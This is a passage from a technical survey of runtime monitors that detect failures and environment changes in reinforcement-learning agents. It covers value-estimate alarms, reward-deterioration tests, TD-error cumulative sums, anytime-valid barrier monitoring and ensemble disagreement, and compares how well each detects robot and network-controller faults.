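Perhaps the simplest alternative is to raise an alarm when the policy is unsure which action to take. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested five measures of this uncertainty on tasks kept out of training. The AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.63, and many were close to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

One reason is that a policy can be uncertain about choices that don't matter. If people randomly opened and closed the gripper while moving an empty arm in the demonstrations, a policy that imitates them will be uncertain about the gripper at those moments, but this won't affect whether it succeeds. The results with TD learning show that the action probabilities still contained useful information, but a network had to learn from labelled runs which uncertainties came before failures.

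The original non-recurrent version of SAFE is a stronger competitor. It adds up a score over the run, and the total can never fall. The total isn't a probability of failure, so it has no meaningful Brier score, but engineers can still set an alarm threshold on it. On new tasks with the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.83, while the best TD-trained predictor reached 0.73. On the other five combinations of policy and robot, the best TD-trained predictor's AUROC was higher by 0.03 to 0.17. This comparison slightly favours TD learning, because it picks the best of up to three TD networks each time.

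The scoring method may help explain the WidowX result. The researchers scored each run by its highest failure score, so one brief spike could make a successful run look like a failure. In one successful simulated run, a TD-trained predictor's failure score rose at about step 140, when the robot got stuck while trying to drop a can of soup into a basket. The score fell after the robot recovered, at about step 275, and rose again as it reached for a second can. These changes were reasonable responses to real difficulties, but scoring by the peak would count them against the predictor. A running total is less sensitive to short spikes.

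An operator setting up an alarm has to make the same choice. A value estimate that drops when the robot gets stuck and rises when it recovers describes the run more accurately. But a robot that stops at the first drop in the estimate will also stop during runs it could have completed.

### Whether value falls when an error begins

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether value estimates respond to errors and recoveries. It compared 21 models on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Each model takes camera images and a written instruction and scores how well the task is going. Some are robotics models, and others are general-purpose systems, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted to estimate progress.

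All the models are separate from any robot policy, and people controlled the robots remotely in the test runs. Most of the models received no examples of the tasks, but a few, including the Robo-Dopamine models, received one demonstration of each task.

For each chosen error, the researchers recorded three kinds of run: one where the robot carried on without correcting the error, one where it corrected the error, and one where it tried to correct it and failed. The value should fall during the error and rise during a repair attempt, then keep rising if the repair worked and fall if it didn't.

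The table gives results for six of the models. The column for finished runs gives the AUROC of each model's final scores as a percentage, except that ties count as mistakes. The column for errors gives the average over the three kinds of run.

| Model | Ranks finished runs correctly | Value falls during the error | Value rises after a successful repair | Value falls after a failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
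| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 59% | 89% | 48% |
| Flora | 90% | 58% | 89% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89% | 58% | 81% | 54% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 86% | 71% | 85% | 49% |
| RoboMeter | 81% | 53% | 80% | 45% |
| RoboFAC | 73% | 70% | 53% | 65% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was very good at recognising a failed run once it was over. But its value estimate fell during the error only 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore have a high AUROC at the end of a run and still give almost no warning when the failure begins.

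Most of the models' value estimates were also too favourable after repair attempts. Flora's value rose after 89% of successful repairs but fell after only 42% of failed ones, so an operator who relied on it would often think a failed repair had worked. RoboFAC's value fell after more of the failed repairs, but it rose after only about half of the successful ones. An alarm based on RoboFAC would probably keep going off after the robot had recovered.

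Some of the low scores may come from the test's assumptions. If a policy nearly always recovers from a certain error, its true value should hardly fall when the error happens. Liu and colleagues test for a loss of progress instead. Because people were controlling the robots, there was no policy whose chance of recovery a model could have estimated. The test also counts only the direction of a change in value, so a tiny change in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one. Neither problem explains why values so often rose after a repair had visibly failed.

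The researchers also measured how close each model's largest drop in value came to the start of the error. Flora did best among the models that received no demonstration, but its largest drop began, on average, a quarter of the run's length away from the start of the error. If errors were spread evenly over the runs, always guessing the middle would do just as well. In one run, RoboFAC's value dropped near the start of the error, but it had already dropped by a larger amount while the robot was working normally. An alarm for sudden drops could have gone off falsely at that earlier drop.

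Values also fluctuated on runs without any errors. Liu and colleagues scored the stability of each model's values on expert runs. A value that rises steadily to the end scores 1, and the highest score was 0.31. An engineer setting an alarm for sudden drops would have to allow for these fluctuations, so the alarm would miss smaller drops caused by real errors.

Tasks with repeated actions caused further problems. On ordinary successful runs, RoboMeter's value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with elapsed time, a proxy for progress. On longer runs where the robot repeated actions and returned to similar-looking scenes, the correlation was 0.02. A rule like the one Du and colleagues used would probably interrupt many of these runs unnecessarily.

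The best models were about as poor at locating errors in the standard tests as they were with a different robot or environment. Flora's average timing error was 25% of the run in the standard tests, 25% with a different robot and 27% in a different environment.

Some models' value estimates also depended little on the instruction. The researchers kept the video of a successful run the same but changed the object, action, location or another requirement in the written instruction. For each kind of change, all four Robo-Dopamine models gave the run exactly the same gain in value under both instructions more than half the time. An alarm based on one of these models would therefore probably not go off if a robot put the wrong cup on the shelf. Flora scored the run higher under the correct instruction in 81% of the tests that changed the object, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 61%.

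## Detecting changed environments from rewards and prediction errors

A robot that opened every door in testing may fail a year later because the building has new, heavier doors or because its camera has slipped. Researchers simulate such changes by training an agent, freezing it, altering its environment and checking whether a monitor detects the change. Some monitors use only the rewards, while others use the TD error, which compares the rewards with the critic's predictions. A monitor based on TD errors also needs the rewards, so it is worth building only if it outperforms one that uses rewards alone.

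### Which signals a change affects

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by the part of the agent-environment interaction they alter. The five categories are changes to the starting states, the sensors, the hardware or software that carries out the policy, the environment's response to actions, and the reward. The table lists the expected effect of each change on a frozen agent whose critic was accurate in training.

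| What changes | Example | Rewards | Value estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The robot starts further from the door | Fall | Low from the start, and correct | Still averages zero |
| Sensors | The camera slips | Fall only if the robot acts worse | May change at once, in either direction | Usually becomes larger |
| Policy hardware or software | A smaller chip rounds the network's numbers | Fall only if the actions get worse | Changes once the robot reaches worse states | Negative on average if the actions get worse |
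| Environment's response | The door is heavier | Usually fall | Falls once progress is visibly slower | Negative on average |
| Reward | Energy use costs more | Fall | Doesn't change | Falls by exactly the extra cost |

These entries follow from the definitions. Wibowo and colleagues compare returns and success rates, not value estimates. The first row applies if the robot sometimes started far from the door in training, so that the critic has learned the values of those states. A monitor for low values would then detect a real fall in performance that a monitor for surprises alone would miss. In the last row, the value estimate is useless because the robot moves exactly as before and the critic's input is the same.

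Two changes can also mask each other. In an example from the paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so nothing computed from the first image alone, including the value estimate, would reveal the change. Once the agent moves, its mirrored movements can reveal the fault.

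Wibowo and colleagues reorganise results from existing benchmarks to show how unevenly such changes affect returns. A simulated HalfCheetah robot trained with PPO normally had a return of 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in its observations cut this to 901, while the same noise in its actions cut it only to 3,790. Noise of the same size may not be equally severe in observations and actions, so this doesn't show that sensor faults are worse in general.

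The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. PIE-G, a method for training agents from images, lost about 17% of its success rate on hand-manipulation tasks after a mild change of camera view and 81% after a larger one, but 24% and 30% after mild and larger changes of colour. In a driving simulator, an agent trained with another method, SVEA, earned slightly more reward under mildly different weather than in training (the training figure is estimated from a published graph). An alarm triggered by unfamiliar images would have interrupted a car that was driving normally.

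### A test that uses only rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for falling rewards that doesn't need a critic, a model of the environment or access to the policy. The operator records the agent's rewards over many normal episodes, and the test then checks whether recent rewards are lower.

Many standard tests assume that measurements are independent, but rewards within an episode usually aren't. A robot that stumbles at one step tends to earn less for many steps afterwards. In 10,000 episodes of a trained HalfCheetah agent, rewards remained correlated over hundreds of steps, and their variance changed during the episode.

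Ignoring these correlations causes false alarms. Suppose a test adds two rewards, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The sum has a variance of 3.8, but a test that assumes independence would use 2. If the rewards follow a bell curve, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 12%. Over hundreds of correlated steps, the error can be far larger.

An engineer could avoid this by treating each episode's total as a single measurement, since the episodes themselves are independent. But the monitor would then have to wait for the episode to end, and it would give noisy steps as much weight as quiet ones. Greenberg and Mannor instead calculate a weighted sum of the individual rewards:

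$$s=\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$$

X is the list of rewards, and the matrix Σ contains the variance of each step's reward and its covariance with the reward at every other step. If the steps are independent, each reward's weight is one divided by its variance. If they are correlated, the weights also account for information that several rewards may share.

In an episode of two steps whose rewards are independent and have variances of 1 and 100, a fault that lowers both rewards by 1 lowers the plain total by 2. The total has a standard deviation of about 10, so this is a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. If each reward is instead weighted by the inverse of its variance, the weights are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum then falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so it falls by about one standard deviation. The plain total would need about 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong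 evidence.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that the weighted test detects a fault at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, provided that the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers every reward by the same amount. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted test is still at least as good as the plain average once it covers enough episodes. They also give a version for faults that affect only part of an episode.

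### Fixing the false-alarm rate

In deployment, the monitor repeats the test many times. On Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pole upright, Greenberg and Mannor checked the rewards 20 times per episode for 30 episodes, or 600 times. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would almost certainly raise at least one while the agent was working normally. The checks overlap, so the engineer can't find the right threshold by assuming they are independent.

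They simulate the whole monitoring period with the reference data. A program draws complete episodes at random and joins them into an artificial run in which nothing has changed. Keeping each episode whole preserves the correlations within it. The program applies the test at every checking time and records the smallest p-value (the chance of rewards at least that low if nothing has changed). After repeating this many times, it sets the threshold so that 5% of the artificial runs would trigger an alarm.

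This worked on all three simulated tasks (Pendulum, HalfCheetah and a walking humanoid), with false-alarm rates close to 5% on new runs under normal conditions. That rate applies to each period of 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. Over 1,000 episodes, a HalfCheetah robot would go through 20 such periods and have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The researchers then altered the tasks, for example by increasing gravity, changing the length of the pendulum's pole or increasing the penalty for effort, and ran each altered task 100 times. The weighted tests detected every increase in the effort penalty on all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. The standard tests, including one on the average reward, detected very few. On Pendulum, the average-reward test failed to detect the change even when the penalty was tripled. Greenberg and Mannor describe the weighted tests'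 advantage as often orders of magnitude.

The large advantage on Pendulum is partly due to the task. The reward at some steps had up to 100,000 times the variance of the reward at others, so a plain average is almost entirely noise. On HalfCheetah the later steps were noisier, and in some cases the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each.

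A larger penalty for effort is also a favourable case. A frozen agent behaves as before, and the change lowers rewards throughout the episode, much as the theory assumes. With a longer pole, some rewards fell but those with the largest weights rose slightly, a kind of change the basic weighted test misses. Running a weighted test alongside two standard ones solved this but slightly reduced sensitivity. With a shorter pole, the weighted test could raise an alarm even though the average reward had risen. Greenberg and Mannor see this as a way to notice small changes before they do damage, but an operator who cares only about the total reward would count it as a false alarm.

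This is the baseline that an alarm based on TD errors should beat. Greenberg and Mannor applied their test only to rewards, but they point out that it works on any signal an agent produces episode by episode. An engineer could therefore run it on rewards and on TD errors and see which detects a fault sooner.

### What a critic could add

The TD errors of a complete episode add up to the return minus the first value estimate, so the critic affects the total only by correcting for how promising the start was. This correction can still help a lot. Suppose half of a robot's episodes start near the door and have an average return of 50, while the rest start far away and average 20. If other sources of variation have a standard deviation of 5, the returns have a standard deviation of 15.8. A fault that lowers returns by 5 shifts them by a third of a standard deviation, but shifts the prediction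 gap by a full standard deviation. A monitor using the gap would need about a tenth as many episodes to detect the fault as one using returns. The weighted reward test could recover part of this advantage, because rewards early in the episode also reflect the starting position.

The critic can also make a change detectable earlier in an episode, if its value estimate falls before the reward does. An exact critic also solves the problem of correlated rewards, because its TD errors at different steps are uncorrelated. Real critics are inexact, so their TD errors may still be correlated from one step to the next.

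*DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023) used TD errors to monitor a policy that routes messages through a mobile ad-hoc network, in which wireless devices relay messages for one another without fixed base stations. At each step, a device decides whether to send a packet to one neighbour or broadcast it to all of them. The researchers trained the policy with PPO on simulated networks of 12 devices. Unlike the robot studies above, they took the value estimates from the agent's own critic, which PPO had trained with the policy.

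The reward in this system is available after deployment because each device can observe everything that determines it. A device earns reward when exactly one neighbour acknowledges a packet, and more if it has just delivered the packet to its final destination. It loses reward if none or several do. An earlier version of the training rewarded every device along the route, but the researchers changed this so that each device could calculate its own TD error.

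The monitor first records TD errors from normal operation. It measures how unusual a new TD error is by its distance from the nearest normal ones, and converts this distance into a p-value. Unusually good surprises therefore count as well as bad ones. A single unusual value is weak evidence, so the monitor adds up a score g:

$$g_t=\max\left(0,\ g_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\alpha}{p_t}\right)$$

Here α is the p-value below which a TD error counts as an outlier. The score rises after an outlier, falls after an ordinary value and never goes below zero. Suppose α is 0.05 and the alarm goes off at a score of 5.

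| Step | p-value | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −1.79 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.01 | +1.61 | 2.53 |
| 6 | 0.005 | +2.30 | 4.83 |
| 7 | 0.01 | +1.61 | 6.44 |

The isolated outlier at step 2 has no lasting effect, but the four in a row from step 4 trigger the alarm. In normal operation the score tends strongly to fall, because it changes by an average of ln 0.05 + 1, or about −2, per step. But if the critic's errors are correlated, outliers will sometimes come in runs even when nothing is wrong.

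The floor at zero matters when a fault begins late. Without it, a thousand normal steps would lower the score to about −2,000, and the score would have to rise all the way back before the monitor could raise an alarm.

Yahja and colleagues tested the monitor with a jammer and with networks of 50 devices. In both cases the TD errors shifted persistently and the score rose. The paper graphs the trade-off between detections and false alarms but doesn't state a detection rate or a delay, and it doesn't compare monitoring the TD error with monitoring the reward alone. The jammer was close to the sending device and stopped it from receiving acknowledgements. That lowers the reward immediately, so a test on rewards would probably have detected the jammer too.

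A TD-error alarm can also go off when the policy still works. Yahja and colleagues write that the routing policy's performance scales properly with network size, but that the TD errors were surprising in very large networks. The critic had learned to make predictions for 12 devices, so its predictions could be wrong for 50 even if the packets arrived. An operator who treated the alarm as a sign of failure might have switched off a working network.

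*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, by Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), provides data that could help compare these signals properly. The researchers ran trained agents in seven simulated environments, including Cart-Pole and the Atari game Pong, and replaced some of the agents' actions with wrong ones. They varied which actions went wrong and how often, and recorded 63,000 runs. They also supply the policies, six of which come from algorithms that train a critic. They didn't test a detection method, so it is still unknown whether TD errors would reveal these faults sooner than rewards do.

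### Predicting the past

Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that does the reverse of a critic, estimating from the present state how much reward the agent should already have collected. The monitor compares this with a running total:

$$\bar G_t=R_t+\gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar G_{t-1}$$

The discount γ now depends on the state, and setting it to zero in a state restarts the total there. In the paper's example, a small drone moves around a loop of four locations, one with a charger. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%. The "reward" is the energy used, and the total restarts at the charger. If an engineer finds the drone at some location, the model gives the energy the drone should have used since its last charge.

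This method needs very little memory because the drone stores only one number, a running total that it updates after each move. Someone can check on the drone weeks later without needing a flight log. But with only the total, the check can't reveal a fault that began and ended before the last charge.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict 20 quantiles of the energy used, so that they could judge how unusual a total was. The model learned from a drone that chose its direction at random, with a correction for the different policy used in the tests. They then ran the drone for 10,000 normal steps followed by 10,000 with a fault. In one test, a navigation fault made the drone fly clockwise 90% of the time instead of 10%. In another, an engine fault made it use an extra 2% of the battery on half of the steps. The reported probability of an anomaly, averaged over 30 repetitions, rose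 after both faults.

That figure is one minus the predicted probability that the total lies within 1 unit of the observed value, which is different from the probability that something is wrong. If normal totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, even a perfectly average total would give an "anomaly probability" of 92%. The researchers encountered this problem on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where they made the arm's movements more erratic or subtracted 1, 5 or 10 from half of the rewards. The reported probability rose after the faults, but it was above 0.8, which they attribute mainly to the large natural variation in rewards. They warn that this makes false alarms more likely.

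Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple heuristics outperform their method on these tasks. They present the method as a demonstration that an agent can learn such knowledge with few computational resources. An engineer who can store a log would probably do better with one of those heuristics.

### Checking whether a surprise matters

The methods above detect that something has changed, but an operator also wants to know whether the robot can still do its job. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) describe an agent that runs a quick test for surprising observations and recalculates its chance of success only when it finds one.

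Before starting a task, the agent simulates it many times with a model of the world. The simulations give a predicted range of observations for each later step and a confidence, which is the estimated chance of an outcome better than a chosen standard. During the task, the agent calculates a surprise index for each observation by adding up the predicted probabilities of all less likely observations. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% for one, 7% for two and 3% for three. If the agent sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. In the experiments, the agent simulated the rest of the task again from its current position when the index was below 0.05.

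The agent had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a grid with craters and patches of dust. Hitting too many craters broke the agent, and dust made its movements unreliable. In one version of the task, the obstacles moved at step 10 without the agent's knowledge. The researchers compared an agent that chose its destination at random, one that assessed the destinations only at the start, and one that reassessed them after surprises. Over 100 attempts each, the agent that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. When the obstacles stayed where they were, it did no better than the agent that assessed once.

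In a second experiment, confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles during the task and rose when they removed them. A simple anomaly detector would have raised an alarm both times, though only adding obstacles made the task harder.

The agent's own Q-values could not have done this, because Conlon and colleagues trained the policies with no obstacles present, which left the Q-values with no information about craters. The confidence came entirely from the separate world model, which was an exact copy of the simulator except that it included only the obstacles the agent knew about. A real robot's model would be less accurate. If a wheel began to slip, for example, and the model was not updated to reflect the fault, new simulations would still include a working wheel. The agent's predictions would then fail repeatedly without its confidence falling.

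A surprise threshold that is too sensitive costs little here, because a false trigger only uses some computing time.

### Tests that an operator can stop at any time

At every step, a monitor has to decide whether the evidence of a change is strong enough to raise an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor's method controls false alarms by simulating a fixed period in advance. With anytime-valid tests, the limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks the result and whenever they decide to stop.

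*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average as the system runs. These conditions make its starting value an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The certificate is therefore similar to a value estimate for an agent whose only reward is 1 for a safety violation. Like a critic, a learned barrier may be wrong in a new environment.

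The test repeatedly bets against the claim that the barrier doesn't rise on average. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the barrier and λ is the size of the bet. It must choose λ before δ is known and keep it small enough that the score can't become negative. If the claim is true, the score doesn't increase on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

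An engineer could use the same construction for a prediction gap. In the earlier example of a door that opens on 90% of attempts, a correct critic has a gap of +0.81 after a success and −7.29 after a failure. To bet that returns are lower than predicted, the monitor multiplies its score by 1 − (λ × gap). With λ at 0.5, a success multiplies the score by 0.595 and a failure by 4.645. On a healthy robot, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.595 + 0.1 × 4.645 = 1. If failures and successes alternate, starting with a failure, the score goes from 1 to 4.6, 2.8, 12.8, 7.6 and 35.5, so the alarm goes off at the fifth attempt.

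This version of the test reacts slowly to faults that begin late. Ten successes reduce the score to 0.0056, and it then takes six consecutive failures, rather than two, to reach 20. The cumulative sum avoids this because it has a floor at zero, but it has no lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. Cao and colleagues address the slow reaction by making the size of the bet depend on recent changes in the barrier. When the barrier has mostly been falling, the monitor bets nothing and its score stays the same, even at the first rise after such a period.

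They also let the threshold vary over the episode. Starting it high prevents early false alarms from brief disturbances and keeps the guarantee, while starting it low gives earlier warnings but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms.

The basic guarantee applies to one episode, because the score restarts with each new one. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 episodes below 5%, an operator could give each episode a limit of 0.005%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Because the evidence multiplies, detection takes only about 3.3 times as long if a fault increases the score by a steady percentage at each step.

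The harder problem for a value alarm is choosing what to test. A learned critic is rarely exact, even in its training environment, so testing whether it is exact can raise an alarm when the agent is working normally. DeepADMR avoids this by comparing new TD errors with those from normal operation, which don't have to average zero. An engineer could likewise test whether the average TD error is worse than its normal level, but would have to estimate that level from recorded runs, so the test's guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

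Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their alarm means that the barrier's conditions no longer fit the system's behavior, and they note that a system can approach an unsafe state without triggering it. Still, the number of unsafe runs fell when they combined the monitor with a preset intervention on a vision-language-action model. Monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

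### When the reward record is wrong

All the tests that use rewards assume that the recorded rewards are correct. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when they aren't. They studied training, where a simulator and the program that trains the agent exchange observations, actions and rewards, often between different computers. They corrupted this exchange on four simulated robot tasks, for example by replacing a value with zero or with the value from the previous step. The faults affected anything from a single value to every value of one kind.

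Learning curves, which plot the agent's reward during training, revealed few of these faults. When a fault affected at most 10% of the values, a check that the agent had improved by a set amount caught no more than one run in ten. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21% of runs, except when every value was wrong. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones in a clean test. So most of the faults the curves missed did little measurable harm to the policy, although they nearly always changed the network's final weights. Gou and Lu caution that this may not hold for real robots or for tasks with rare rewards.

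The most misleading fault set every reward to zero. Rewards on Pendulum are never positive, so the log showed a perfect return of 0 while the policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639. If the same fault occurred in a deployed agent, a test for falling rewards would register an improvement. A TD-error monitor could detect the fault if it also responded to positive errors. If a critic's estimates imply a reward of −5 at the next step and the recorded reward is 0, the TD error is +5. Positive errors would recur for as long as the true rewards were negative.

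Gou and Lu's own solution keeps one record beside the simulator and another beside the training program, and compares the two step by step, without using statistics. In the 585 faulty runs where they used it, it found every fault and identified the step where the fault began. It raised no false alarms on fault-free runs. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to the training time. It can't detect a fault inside the environment itself, such as a broken sensor that sends the same wrong reward to both records.

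## Disagreement among value estimates in unfamiliar situations

A monitor can also look for unfamiliar situations by checking whether several critics disagree about the value of a state, which doesn't require any record of the rewards.

A single value estimate can't show whether a situation is unfamiliar, because a network outputs a number for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a robot's critic has learned that a 20 kg door has a value of 8 and a 30 kg door has a value of 6. If it has fitted a straight line to these values, it will predict 2 for a 50 kg door. Another critic might fit the same data with a curve that levels off, and predict 5. Either number could be the correct value of some familiar state, so an operator can only tell that they are guesses by comparing the two critics, which agree at 20 and 30 kg but differ by 3 at 50 kg.

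Researchers call such a group of critics an ensemble. Engineers give each network different starting weights and sometimes also train each one on a different part of the data.

### Lack of data and chance

Critics can disagree because they were trained on too little data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains however much data engineers collect.

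Suppose an agent tries a door that opens on 90% of attempts, and the reward is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward from one attempt has a standard deviation of 0.3. If five critics each learn from ten attempts of their own, their estimates are typically about 0.09 away from the true value of 0.9. With 1,000 attempts each, the typical error falls to about 0.009 and the estimates nearly agree. But the outcome of the next attempt is as uncertain as before, since one in ten still fails.

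Close agreement also doesn't mean the robot will succeed. If another door opens on only 10% of attempts, critics trained on 1,000 attempts each will agree just as closely on a value of 0.1. An alarm based only on disagreement wouldn't go off at this door, but one for low values would.

### Unfamiliar states in deep Q-learning

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained a Q-learning agent to cross a small grid with a wall down the middle. During training, the agent always started in the left half and the goal was always in the right half. They then swapped the start and goal sides, which produced states the agent had never encountered.

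The study compared two ways of getting several estimates from one network. The first gives the network ten output layers, or heads, and trains each head on a random subset of the training data, averaging a fifth of the total. The second, dropout, switches off a random 5% of the neurons on each of ten passes and measures how much the output varies.

Throughout 10,000 training episodes, the ten heads disagreed more in the swapped grid than in the familiar one. With dropout, the variation was sometimes greater in the swapped grid and sometimes in the familiar one, so no single threshold would have worked throughout training. This is probably because dropout's variation comes from switching off neurons, and more data doesn't necessarily reduce it. A version of dropout that learns how many neurons to switch off did no better.

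Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to build a classifier that flags a state as unfamiliar when the variance of its value estimates exceeds the average on the training data by more than one standard deviation. If the variances followed a bell curve, the classifier would wrongly flag about 16% of familiar states.

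The researchers tested the alarm on the grid and on a simulated lunar lander, moving the start, goal or landing pad further and further from the training positions. The table gives F1 scores for separating familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Grid | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The heads' lowest F1 score is hardly better than the 0.667 that an alarm that always went off would get if half the states were unfamiliar. This lowest score came from the smallest change to the grid, which moved the start and the goal by one column each. At least 64% of the combinations of start and goal columns also occurred in training, so many of the states that the test counted as unfamiliar were not new to the agent. The heads' highest score on the grid came from a larger change, which put every goal in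 a new column.

In both tasks, the agent's return fell as disagreement among the heads rose, so the alarm responded to changes that harmed performance. Dropout showed no such pattern, and in one comparison its uncertainty dropped sharply while the return was falling. The experiments used only deterministic tasks, where an action always has the same result, so they don't show how well the heads would distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the task.

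### Three alarms for a video player

Online video players download a video in short chunks and choose a picture quality for each one. Pensieve is a controller trained by reinforcement learning to make this choice. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested three alarms that switch control to a simpler program, Buffer-Based, when Pensieve runs on an unfamiliar network. Buffer-Based chooses the quality based on how much video the player has already stored.

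Both programs aim for a high quality-of-experience score:

$$\mathrm{QoE}=\sum_{k\ge 1}\left(b_k-\mu\,s_k\right)-\sum_{k\ge 2}\left|b_k-b_{k-1}\right|$$

Here b is the bitrate of a chunk, which determines its picture quality, s is the time the video stalls while the chunk downloads, and μ is the penalty for stalling. Suppose μ is 4.3 per second and the last chunk was at 2 megabits per second. Moving up to 3 adds 3 to the score and subtracts 1 for the change in bitrate. If the move also causes a one-second stall, that subtracts another 4.3, for a net result of −2.3. Staying at 2 without a stall would have added 2. The player can measure the bitrate and stall time itself, so an operator could also use the tests on received rewards described earlier, but Rotman and colleagues didn't include such a test.

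The first alarm detects unusual inputs. A one-class support vector machine learns which patterns of recent download speeds are normal, and the alarm goes off after three unusual patterns in a row. The second alarm compares the choices of five Pensieve agents that differ only in their starting weights. The third compares five value functions, all trained for the policy of a single agent.

At each step, the two ensemble alarms discard the two outputs furthest from the average and measure the disagreement among the other three. If five value estimates are 10, 10, 10, 2 and 3, the average is 7, so the alarm discards the 2 and the 3 and finds no disagreement. This protects against a faulty network but can also remove the only warning. The alarm goes off when the variation in disagreement over the last five steps stays high enough for several steps in a row, so value functions that always disagreed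 by the same large amount would never trigger it.

The researchers used recorded speeds from a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, along with four artificial sets of speeds. They trained Pensieve on each of the six sets separately and tested each trained version on all six, which gave six familiar combinations and 30 unfamiliar ones.

To compare the alarms fairly, Rotman and colleagues fixed the settings of the alarm for unusual inputs, then set the thresholds of the other two so that all three gave the same quality of experience on the familiar network. Otherwise, an alarm could have looked better on unfamiliar networks only because it was more sensitive, which would also have caused more needless switches on familiar ones.

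On all six familiar networks, Pensieve scored lower with an alarm than without one, because the alarms sometimes handed control to Buffer-Based when Pensieve would have done better. Pensieve with an alarm still scored higher than Buffer-Based alone. The paper shows the size of the drop in score only in a graph.

On unfamiliar networks, Pensieve without an alarm usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three alarms improved its average, median and worst results over the 30 combinations. The alarm for unusual inputs had the best average and the best worst case, while the alarm for disagreement among value functions had the best single result. Their medians were about the same.

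Disagreement among agents had a slightly better median than either of the other two signals, but its worst case was much lower and its average was below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies, so they often disagreed on familiar networks too. Matching this alarm to the others therefore required a high threshold, which made it miss real trouble. The five value functions avoided this problem because they all evaluated the same policy.

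The averages may be misleading because the researchers scaled the scores on each network so that random choice gets 0 and Buffer-Based gets 1. Suppose random choice scores −100 and Buffer-Based scores 50 on one network. A controller that scores −25 gets a scaled score of 0.5. On another network, random choice scores 40 and Buffer-Based again scores 50, so a controller that scores −50 gets a scaled score of −9. The controllers fell short of Buffer-Based by similar amounts, 75 and 100 points, but the second result would dominate an average. A few networks on which random choice did nearly as well as Buffer-Based could therefore have decided which alarm had the best average.

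Rotman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two better alarms to what each one responds to. The alarm for unusual inputs switches away from Pensieve whenever the network looks unfamiliar, even if Pensieve is performing well. The value functions may still agree on an unfamiliar network, which leaves Pensieve in control. This helps when Pensieve is still the better program but hurts performance badly when it isn't. The value functions' lower worst-case result suggests that they sometimes gave too little warning when Pensieve was doing badly, though the unusual way of measuring disagreement may be part of the reason.

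The alarm for unusual inputs also trained much faster, in less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value function and about eight hours for each extra agent. All three took at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which hardly matters when each chunk lasts four seconds.

### Rules for known weaknesses

An operator can also look for a controller's weaknesses before deployment and write rules for them. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) does this for Pensieve and two other controllers. Its system, ReGuard, searches for network conditions under which the controller does much worse than a reference program would, because searching for low scores alone would mostly find networks so bad that no program could do well.

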